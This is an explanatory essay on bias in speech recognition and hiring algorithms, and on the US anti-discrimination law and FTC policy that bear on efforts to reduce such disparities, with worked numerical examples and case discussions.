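When a speech recogniser makes more errors for some people, they spend more time correcting it. Choi and Choi call this "temporal taxation". Two people might both order a pizza by voice, but one takes thirty seconds and the other three minutes. A test that counts completed orders would find no difference.

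Choi and Choi estimate that a professional who has twenty voice interactions a day could lose more than 180 hours a year. The calculation goes like this:

1. Noticing an error, repeating the words and checking the correction takes 10 to 15 seconds.
2. A five-minute customer service call could therefore take an AAE speaker 2 to 3 minutes longer.
3. Twenty interactions a day might cost 30 to 45 minutes.
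4. Over a year, this comes to more than 180 hours.

The last step works only at the top of the range. Over about 250 working days, 45 minutes a day is 187.5 hours, but 30 minutes a day is 125. The second step also relies on an unstated guess. Two minutes at 10 seconds per correction, or three minutes at 15 seconds, is 12 extra corrections per call. If the caller says 400 words, an error rate of 35% instead of 19% would produce 64 extra errors, so Choi and Choi implicitly assume that callers correct about one in five. That may be roughly right for a phone call, but someone dictating a contract would correct nearly all of them, and someone asking for a song might correct one. A company could measure the extra time directly by timing people on the same tasks, as Choi and Choi recommend.

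Speech recognition errors interrupt people while they are explaining something. Choi and Choi expect speakers to respond with shorter, simpler sentences, until a story about a mistaken bill becomes "BILL. WRONG. FORTY. DOLLARS. JANUARY." They base this prediction on research into how people adapt to voice assistants, and did not test it on speakers of different dialects. In a job interview, the interruptions could also make an applicant seem less confident.

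The system controls the pace of the call. It can prompt a caller to repeat herself any number of times, but she can't slow it down or change how it processes her speech. This unequal control affects every caller, including those whose speech the system recognises perfectly. It burdens speakers of African American English (AAE) more only because they encounter more errors. It is also the easiest burden to relieve, since a company could let callers type or reach a person at any point without improving the recogniser.

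Choi and Choi want auditors to measure these burdens, for example under New York City's law on hiring tools, and companies to design recognisers that work for different dialects from the start, as architects build ramps before any wheelchair user asks for one. This would help AAE speakers, who have no right to an accommodation, and disabled applicants who are afraid to request one.

### What people report when recognisers fail them

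Mengesha and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, asked 30 African American users to keep a two-week diary about voice technology, recording videos and answering questions about moments when it worked or failed. Twenty-eight said they changed how they spoke so the technology would understand them. Twenty-three felt frustrated when it made errors, and about half felt angry. Six said the errors made them think about their race. Most blamed the technology, but five blamed the way they spoke.

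These numbers don't measure how common such experiences are, because the researchers selected from a survey of 1,865 people only those who had errors and already believed that the way they talked was the cause. The study also had no white comparison group. It is better evidence of what the burdens are like for people who have them. One woman said she might as well have typed the message herself, since she had to reread it and fix the words.

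In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. Most felt that voice technology ignored their cultural background and needed constant adjustment. Many recognised that it wasn't designed for them, yet still felt inadequate when it failed. The survey had no comparison group and recruited some participants at a conference of Black engineers, so it can't give national rates.

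Most participants were still willing to help improve the technology. Choi and Choi would call it extraction if a company used such people's recordings to improve its product for others while the product continued to fail them.

### Whose disrespect is it?

A recogniser can't disrespect anyone in Eidelson's sense, because it doesn't weigh anybody's interests. Choi and Choi's own definition, that disrespect reduces people to examples of a category, also fits badly. A recogniser that mistranscribes an AAE speaker has processed her speech much as it would process anyone's, without categorising her.

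Their phrase "systematic and persistent" suggests a better answer. A gap usually persists for years because the people who could reduce it work on other things. Imagine two firms whose recognisers have the same gap. One discovered it last week and is already paying speakers of African American English for recordings. The other has known since 2020 and has never tried to fix it. Both recognisers waste the same amount of customers' time, but only the second firm has clearly disrespected Black customers, because its inaction gives their interests too little weight.

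The second firm might say that it never decided anything. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) argues that choices about training data, benchmarks and supported dialects work as policies even if nobody wrote them down. This shows that people made choices, but not that they knew the consequences. A firm that tried hard to close the gap and failed would also have a good defence.

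D.K. seems to have been angry at people as well as the software. In an account published by the ACLU of Maine, she called the advice about active listening "deeply offensive" and said that the people interpreting the results didn't understand Deaf communication.

### One recogniser at four stages

Suppose a firm supplies the recogniser for the scored interviews described earlier. The recogniser's error rate stays at 10% of words for mainstream speakers and 20% for AAE speakers, and the pass mark stays at eight of ten terms.

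At first the firm tests on AAE recordings, but the speakers happen to use few features of the dialect, so it finds no gap. Later, better recordings become available and the firm doesn't use them. Then a customer reports the gap, and managers postpone the repair to work on other product features. Finally, a large client says it likes having fewer Black applicants get through, and the firm cancels the repair to please the client.

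| Stage | Treatment claim in the US | Impact claim in the US | Moral judgement of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown gap | None | Available | Harm without fault |
| Gap it should have tested for | Very weak | Available | Negligence |
| Known gap left alone | Weak, but the delay is evidence | Available, and stronger if it refused a good alternative | Disregard for AAE speakers |
| Gap kept because it excludes people | Strong | Available | Deliberate exclusion |

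A disparate impact claim is available at every stage if the interview causes a disparity that the employer can't justify. The employer's knowledge matters mainly at the last step of the claim, because an employer can hardly refuse an alternative that nobody has told it about. A deaf applicant's right to an accommodation doesn't depend on these stages either, since it normally begins with her request.

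The third and fourth stages can look the same from outside, but the firm would accept a free repair at the third stage and refuse one at the fourth, because by then the client wants the errors.

If the firm sold only a phone assistant, American law on race discrimination probably wouldn't cover the first three stages. The firm first acts with intent at the fourth, so a customer could then at least try to sue under the old statute on contracts, which requires intent.

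## Can disparities be reduced without treating people by group?

An employer that wants to close a gap in its hiring model has to know applicants' groups, because it must compare results by group to find the gap and to check whether a repair has worked. Disparate impact law encourages this, because an employer can lose a case by refusing a less discriminatory alternative. But Title VII also forbids employers to disadvantage anyone because of race. If an employer changes its model so that more Black applicants pass, and the number of jobs stays the same, some white applicants who would have been hired under the old model will be rejected, and they can claim that race was the reason.

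### Ricci v. DeStefano

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to write the exams. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, the consultants interviewed officers, rode with them on duty and took their questions from manuals that the fire chief approved. Candidates had three months to study. One candidate, Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, said he spent more than $1,000 to buy the books and pay a neighbour to read them onto tape, and studied 8 to 13 hours a day.

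| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58.1%) | 6 of 19 (31.6%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

The pass rates for Black and Hispanic candidates were between 34% and 59% of the white rate, well below four-fifths. The city's charter required managers to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers on the list, so only ten people were eligible for the eight open lieutenant jobs, and all ten were white. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city threw the results out. A group of white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued, and in 2009 the Court ruled for them five to four.

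The city said it had only wanted to avoid liability for disparate impact. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed that this was its aim, but said it had pursued it by rejecting the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white". Rejecting them for that reason was disparate treatment unless the city had a lawful justification.

Kennedy then had to decide what would justify it. The firefighters argued that nothing could, or that only an actual violation of disparate impact law could. The city argued that a good-faith belief was enough. Kennedy thought that requiring an actual violation would nearly end voluntary compliance, and that accepting a good-faith belief would encourage employers to discard useful tests at the first sign of a disparity. He adopted a rule from earlier constitutional cases. Before an employer takes a race-based action to avoid disparate impact liability, it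 needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable if it did nothing.

A large gap in pass rates does not meet this standard, because it satisfies only the first of the three steps. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had turned down an equally valid alternative with less impact, and it had such evidence for neither. Its best argument was that weighting the written and oral parts differently would have let it consider Black candidates, but it couldn't show that this weighting would have been equally good at identifying qualified officers.

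An employer that runs its hiring model, dislikes the racial mix of the shortlist and discards it is in much the same position as New Haven. But under the opinion, Title VII lets an employer consider, before it gives a test, "how to design that test or practice in order to provide a fair opportunity" to people of every race. New Haven's consultants had done this by deliberately over-representing minority firefighters when they studied the job, so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates. Kennedy cited this as evidence of careful work. Nobody had challenged the oversampling, so the Court did not rule on whether it was lawful, but Kennedy's praise suggests that he thought it was.

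### Separate cut-offs

The most direct way to reduce a disparity is to keep the model unchanged and give each group its own cut-off. Suppose a model estimates each applicant's probability of doing the job well, and the employer selects everyone at 50% or above. Selecting an applicant at 48% has a 52% chance of being a mistake, compared with 48% for rejecting them, so it adds 0.04 expected mistakes. In general, reversing the decision about a person with probability p adds |2p − 1| expected mistakes, so reversing the decisions closest to the cut-off adds the fewest.

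Suppose the model selects 6 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, and the employer wants 5 of each. The employer accepts the two strongest women the model had rejected, with probabilities of 48% and 44%, and rejects the weakest man it had selected, with a probability of 53%. This adds 0.04 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.22 expected mistakes among the 20 people. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved that no other method can reach the same selection rates with fewer expected mistakes if the probabilities are correct. The method also never selects a weaker candidate over a stronger one from the same group.

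It is probably illegal for employers, though. Since 1991 Title VII has forbidden them to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a model's score decides who gets an interview, a judge would have little reason to accept that it isn't a "test".

### Using the trait only in training

Developers have looked for methods that reduce a disparity without giving the finished model anyone's race or sex. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes. The training procedure uses data on each person's group to keep the model's decisions from correlating with group membership, while also keeping errors low. The finished model uses only the other features, so it satisfies the formal condition for avoiding disparate treatment.

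To see how such a model closes the gap, Lipton and colleagues invented data on 2,000 job candidates. The employer had hired on experience alone, and a candidate with about ten years of it had an even chance of being hired. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so the employer hired far more men. The data also included hair length. Women had longer hair on average, but it had no effect on hiring.

They then trained a model using a method from Zafar and colleagues. By rewarding long hair, the model almost equalised the hiring rates, with women's at 105% of men's. The training procedure could not raise women's scores directly, so it raised the scores of people who resembled women. Several women with more than 12 years of experience missed out on jobs they would have got under the old system, because their hair was short. Several long-haired men got jobs that their experience would not have earned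 them.

Suppose the model adds 0.3 points per centimetre of hair to a candidate's years of experience and hires anyone with at least 14 points. A woman with 12 years of experience and 5 centimetres of hair scores 13.5 and is rejected, while a man with 8 years and 25 centimetres scores 15.5 and is hired. With separate cut-offs for women and men, the employer could have hired the most experienced candidates from each group.

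Few employers would put hair length in a hiring model, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Faculty had judged about the same share of men and women to be good enough. The researchers introduced a bias by changing a quarter of the successful women to rejections, then trained models on the altered records. The remaining features, such as country and research interests, predicted an applicant's sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, the correction turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including those of 5 women whose other features were more typical of men.

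Without a correction, the model selected women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The hidden-trait method could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate cut-offs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and could reach almost 100% by lowering accuracy by less than another percentage point.

The researchers then compared the methods on five public datasets. The table gives the selection rate of the protected group as a percentage of the other group's, with accuracy in brackets.

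| Dataset and trait | No correction | Trait used only in training | Separate cut-offs, at the accuracy in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 31% (0.85) | 29% (0.85) | 53% |
| Marketing, marital status | 82% (0.89) | 102% (0.89) | 100% |
| Credit, sex | 88% (0.82) | 85% (0.74) | 100% |
| Staff turnover, marital status | 65% (0.87) | 69% (0.86) | 100% |
| Customer turnover, marital status | 49% (0.80) | 84% (0.79) | 100% |

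The hidden-trait method worked well on the marketing data and fairly well on customer turnover. On the credit data, it made both the disparity and the accuracy worse. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to an approximation in the particular method they tested, so a better method might improve on the results in the table. But they also prove that no model that can't see the trait can do better than separate cut-offs.

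A method that withholds the protected trait from a model when it makes decisions can match the results of separate cut-offs for each group if the other features fully reveal the trait. For example, if a form asks whether the applicant is a husband or a wife, a flexible enough model can infer the sex of married applicants and in effect apply a different cut-off to each sex. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model deserves as much legal suspicion as one that uses sex openly, and that the method gives developers an incentive to add features that predict sex but not job performance. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which Lipton co-wrote, warns that these methods could amplify the injustice they are meant to correct.

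The legal argument for the method is that it uses one rule for everybody, which the developer sets before anyone applies. This fits Kennedy's remarks on designing a test. But the short-haired woman with 12 years of experience might have her own claim. In Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins (1989), the Supreme Court treated an employer's complaints that a woman was not feminine enough as evidence of sex discrimination. It would be hard to defend a model as benefiting women if it marks them down for looking like men.

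### Changing the data

A developer can also change what the model learns from. In the earlier example of younger and older applicants, training picked rule 1, which did badly on older people, because they supplied only 10% of the data. Now suppose the developer counts each older person's record three times. The older group's weight rises from 10% to 25% of the total, and the average errors become

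- rule 1: (0.75 × 5%) + (0.25 × 30%) = 11.25%
- rule 2: (0.75 × 10%) + (0.25 × 10%) = 10%

so training picks rule 2. Any weight above 2.25 is enough. Reweighting adds no information, though. It only changes which mistakes training tries hardest to avoid, sometimes at the price of more mistakes overall.

Collecting new records can do better, because it may reveal a third rule that works for both groups. It also seems to be the safest option legally. It resembles what New Haven's consultants did when they over-represented minority firefighters in their research, and it makes the model more accurate for people it used to misclassify. Reweighting is a little riskier, since the developer picks the weight for its effect on a group.

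Some developers go further and change the labels, such as by changing some rejections in a disadvantaged group to acceptances. This corrects an error if there is good evidence that the old decisions were prejudiced, as in Xiang's example of women whom managers had unfairly denied promotions. But a developer who just flips labels until the selection rates match is adjusting the results by group at an earlier stage, and would have difficulty avoiding the ban on adjusted test scores.

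### Searching among equally accurate models

Two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. One might wrongly reject 40 women and 10 men, while another wrongly rejects 25 of each. Developers rarely notice this because they usually stop training once the accuracy is good enough. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that equally accurate models with smaller disparities are common enough that the law should expect companies to look for them before deploying a model in hiring, lending or housing.

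The search is simple to describe:

1. Train many models, varying the features, the settings and the random starting point.
2. Discard any that are less accurate than the business needs.
3. Measure the disparity of the rest and pick the model with the smallest.
4. Measure that model again on people who played no part in the first three steps.

The last step matters because a model's gap can look small by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 8 percentage points. If the developer tests them on 500 people from each group, and about 30% of people pass, chance will typically move each measured gap by about 2.9 points. If those errors were independent, the luckiest model would appear to have a gap of less than 1 point. In practice, the models are tested on the same people and agree about most of them, so chance would produce a smaller false improvement, but only a fresh test can show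 how much of the measured improvement is real.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) raises a central objection to purely numerical definitions. With hindsight, one can nearly always construct a model that would have been less discriminatory for a particular set of past applicants. But that model may have been impossible to find beforehand, and it may not work on the next set. The paper concludes that courts will have to ask whether a company's search for a less discriminatory model was reasonable.

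There are also mathematical limits on reducing disparities. Take two groups of 100 applicants again, with 50 qualified people in one and 20 in the other. A perfect model has a 30-point gap in selection rates, and each mistake can narrow it by at most one point. A model that is 90% accurate makes 20 mistakes among the 200 people, so its gap can't be smaller than 10 points. Closing the gap completely takes at least 30 mistakes. A claimant who demands a model that is both 90% accurate and equal in its selection rates is therefore asking for something impossible. Laufer and colleagues also show that finding the best possible model is computationally intractable in the worst case, but that searches that take little computation often find a better one.

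For simpler models, a search can sometimes settle whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for linear models, which add up points for each feature. The method either returns a model that meets the lender's requirements with a smaller disparity, or proves that no linear model can do so on that data. The proof would be useful to a lender in court, but it doesn't rule out a different kind of model or one with better features, so a claimant would look for those next.

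### Is choosing a neutral model for its effects discriminatory?

When a developer searches for a model with smaller disparities between groups, the resulting model does not take protected traits as inputs and applies the same rule to everyone. But the developer selected it because of its effects on groups.

The law professor Pauline Kim defends much of this practice in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that many ways of removing bias from a model don't disadvantage anyone because of race, so they aren't disparate treatment and need no special justification. New Haven discarded the results of an exam that firefighters had studied for months to take, under rules they knew, but an applicant has no comparable claim to a model that the employer considered and never used. Nor did the employer depart from a single correct model, since the rejected ones were just as accurate and would have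 picked different people. Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), goes further, arguing that even some openly race-conscious design could be lawful because both Title VII and the Constitution leave some room for affirmative action.

The structure of Title VII supports Kim. The third step of a disparate impact claim turns on whether the employer refused an alternative with less impact, and an employer can't know which alternatives have less impact without comparing them. Congress can hardly have required this comparison while making it illegal to act on the result.

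Supporters of a colour-blind rule reply that legality depends on the employer's purpose. If an employer picks model 2 because more Black applicants pass, then a white applicant whom only model 1 would have selected has lost a job because of a decision about race. Choosing a model that is neutral on paper can still be disparate treatment, as it is when an employer adopts a neutral rule to exclude people. Kennedy did not accept New Haven's good intentions as a defence, and Scalia was troubled by this kind of "racial thumb on the scales". The Supreme Court has also become less tolerant of such decisions since Bent and Kim wrote. In 2023 it struck down affirmative action in university admissions and warned universities not to do indirectly what they may not do directly.

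Suppose instead that an employer has two equally accurate models and picks the one that selects fewer Black applicants, for that reason. Nearly everyone would call this intentional discrimination, so Kim's side can't defend every choice between neutral models. It has to argue that removing an unnecessary disparity is different from creating one. In the terms of the Feeney case, it can say that an employer that creates a disparity acts "because of" the harm to Black applicants, while one that removes a disparity acts "in spite of" the loss to some white applicants. A critic who thinks employers should be colour-blind will answer that when there are 50 jobs, more for one group means fewer for another.

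Kim's side is more convincing when the employer chooses between equally good models before anyone applies. Nobody is entitled to the other model, and the employer could acceptably choose by coin toss. Her argument gets weaker as the search departs from those conditions. An employer that gives up accuracy to get closer to a racial target, or reruns last month's applications through a new model because it disliked the shortlist, is acting much more like New Haven.

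### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about admissions to four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The case could affect how governments choose neutral rules. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) explains that the district began to consider the poverty levels of applicants' schools after consultants reviewed its admissions. The share of Asian American students, who mostly attended richer schools, then fell. The district now admits students by lottery from those with good enough test scores, but students at richer schools need higher scores to enter the lottery.

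A group of parents sued in 2020, alleging that the district designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans still made up a larger share of admitted students than of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy must show that their group's share of admitted students was smaller than its share of applicants.

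Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants, and a new policy cuts its share of places from 45% to 35%. The group has lost more than a fifth of its places compared with the old policy, but its share is still larger than its share of the applicant pool, so it would have no case if the pool were the baseline. The parents say that using the pool as the baseline would let a government "set specific racial targets, hit them, and avoid even an inquiry" into its intentions. The district says its lottery is colour-blind.

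A city that picks one hiring model over another is in a similar position. If it switches to a less discriminatory model and white applicants still pass at a higher rate than others, the lower courts' rule would stop a white applicant's constitutional claim at the outset. Without that rule, the applicant could ask a court to examine why the city switched, and the main evidence against the city would be the records of its search, which include comparisons by race. Careful records would still help the city defend itself against a disparate impact claim.

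The effect on private employers would be indirect, since the Constitution's equal protection clause doesn't bind them. PRRAC (2026), a civil rights organisation that favours the policy, notes that a lower court could still uphold it even if the parents win. PRRAC is more worried that some justices will go beyond the question and cast doubt on neutral policies with racial aims in general.

### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

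The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceiving consumers, has addressed bias reduction as a possible source of deception. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released on 1 July, says that a company may deceive consumers if it steers its system's output away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. A company may avoid deceiving consumers by telling them the truth about its model's aims, but it must make clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of theirs.

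An FTC press release (2026) says that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC objects in its proposal that the original Colorado act made AI companies responsible for avoiding disparate impacts, including some caused by how a customer used the output.

Read literally, the proposal threatens some methods of reducing bias more than others. A vendor that advertises the most accurate hiring score on the market, and secretly lowers its accuracy to shrink a gap, may well be misleading the employers who buy it. But a vendor that chooses among equally accurate models does not lower accuracy, and one that corrects prejudiced labels, or collects data on people its model used to misjudge, makes the model more accurate. A cautious company may not feel safe relying on these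 distinctions. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) described the proposal as covering companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses.

The FTC's proposal drew objections from several political directions. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law complains in *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026) that the FTC cites no consumer whom a company deceived by complying with a civil rights or AI law. It disputes the premise that users "overwhelmingly trust" AI systems to serve their objectives, citing surveys that found widespread distrust. It also fears that companies will stop trying to comply with older laws on disparate impact. It thinks the FTC could call it deceptive to repair a tenant screening system that approves white applicants and rejects similar Black ones. This objection seems unfair if the applicants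 are equally good tenants, since the repair would make the system more accurate. But the worry is fair if biased landlord records make the Black applicants look like worse tenants.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that obeying a state law can't be deceptive, and that only Congress could override state AI laws, which it has repeatedly failed to block. EFF, a digital rights group, says the FTC misdescribes the Colorado law, which covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance. The libertarian Cato Institute objects to the FTC becoming an "arbiter of truth". Free Press (2026) notes that the agency's earlier AI cases concerned companies' deceptive claims about their own products, a much narrower use of the same power.

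Another difficulty is that accuracy depends on what the software is supposed to predict. The hospital software that ranked patients by predicted cost was accurate about cost but misleading about illness. If a company had retrained it to predict illness, it would have become less accurate about cost and more accurate about illness. The proposal's standard is what users reasonably expect, and a hospital looking for its sickest patients would presumably expect accuracy about illness.

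### When nobody has to lose a place

Adding recordings of African American English to a speech recogniser's training data can reduce its errors on that dialect without making transcripts worse for anyone else, because the number of correct transcripts isn't fixed. Fine-tuning on such recordings has already reduced the gap in error rates, though it hasn't closed it. A firm that does this takes group membership into account, but it would be hard to find anyone with a complaint of disparate treatment, because nobody is worse off.

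If the firm pays only Black people to record their voices, however, a white speaker of the dialect could object under the statute guaranteeing an equal right to make contracts. Recruiting people by how they speak avoids this objection. It also gives the recogniser more useful data than recruiting by race, since many Black Americans use few features of the dialect.

The contrast with hiring is weaker when the recogniser is small. A model that has to run on a cheap phone has limited capacity, and learning one dialect better may mean learning another slightly worse. Suppose its error rate is 10% for mainstream speakers and 20% for speakers of African American English, and that retraining changes these to 11% and 14%. The gap falls from 10 points to 3. But if 90% of users are mainstream speakers, the average error rate rises from 11% to 11.3%, and a firm that judges its models by the average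 will reject the new one. Mainstream speakers now lose a little accuracy so that others can gain more, which makes the decision more like one about hiring. A larger model, or one that adapts to each user's voice, could avoid the trade-off.

A limited budget creates a similar conflict. A firm that can afford 1,000 hours of new recordings has to divide them among speakers of African American English and Scottish English, people who stutter, and everyone else whose speech its recogniser transcribes badly. Whatever split it chooses, some of them will wait longer for better transcripts, although the ones they get now won't become any worse.

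When an employer uses transcripts to choose between applicants, more accurate transcripts can also mean that someone loses a place. In the scored interview described earlier, cutting the recogniser's error rate on African American English to the mainstream rate would raise a speaker's chance of passing from 68% to 93%, the same as an equally good mainstream speaker's. If the employer has only 50 places, some mainstream speakers will now miss out, because they no longer benefit from errors in their competitors' transcripts. Even someone who believes in a strictly colour-blind rule should find that loss easy to accept, since the repaired system scores each applicant on what she actually said.
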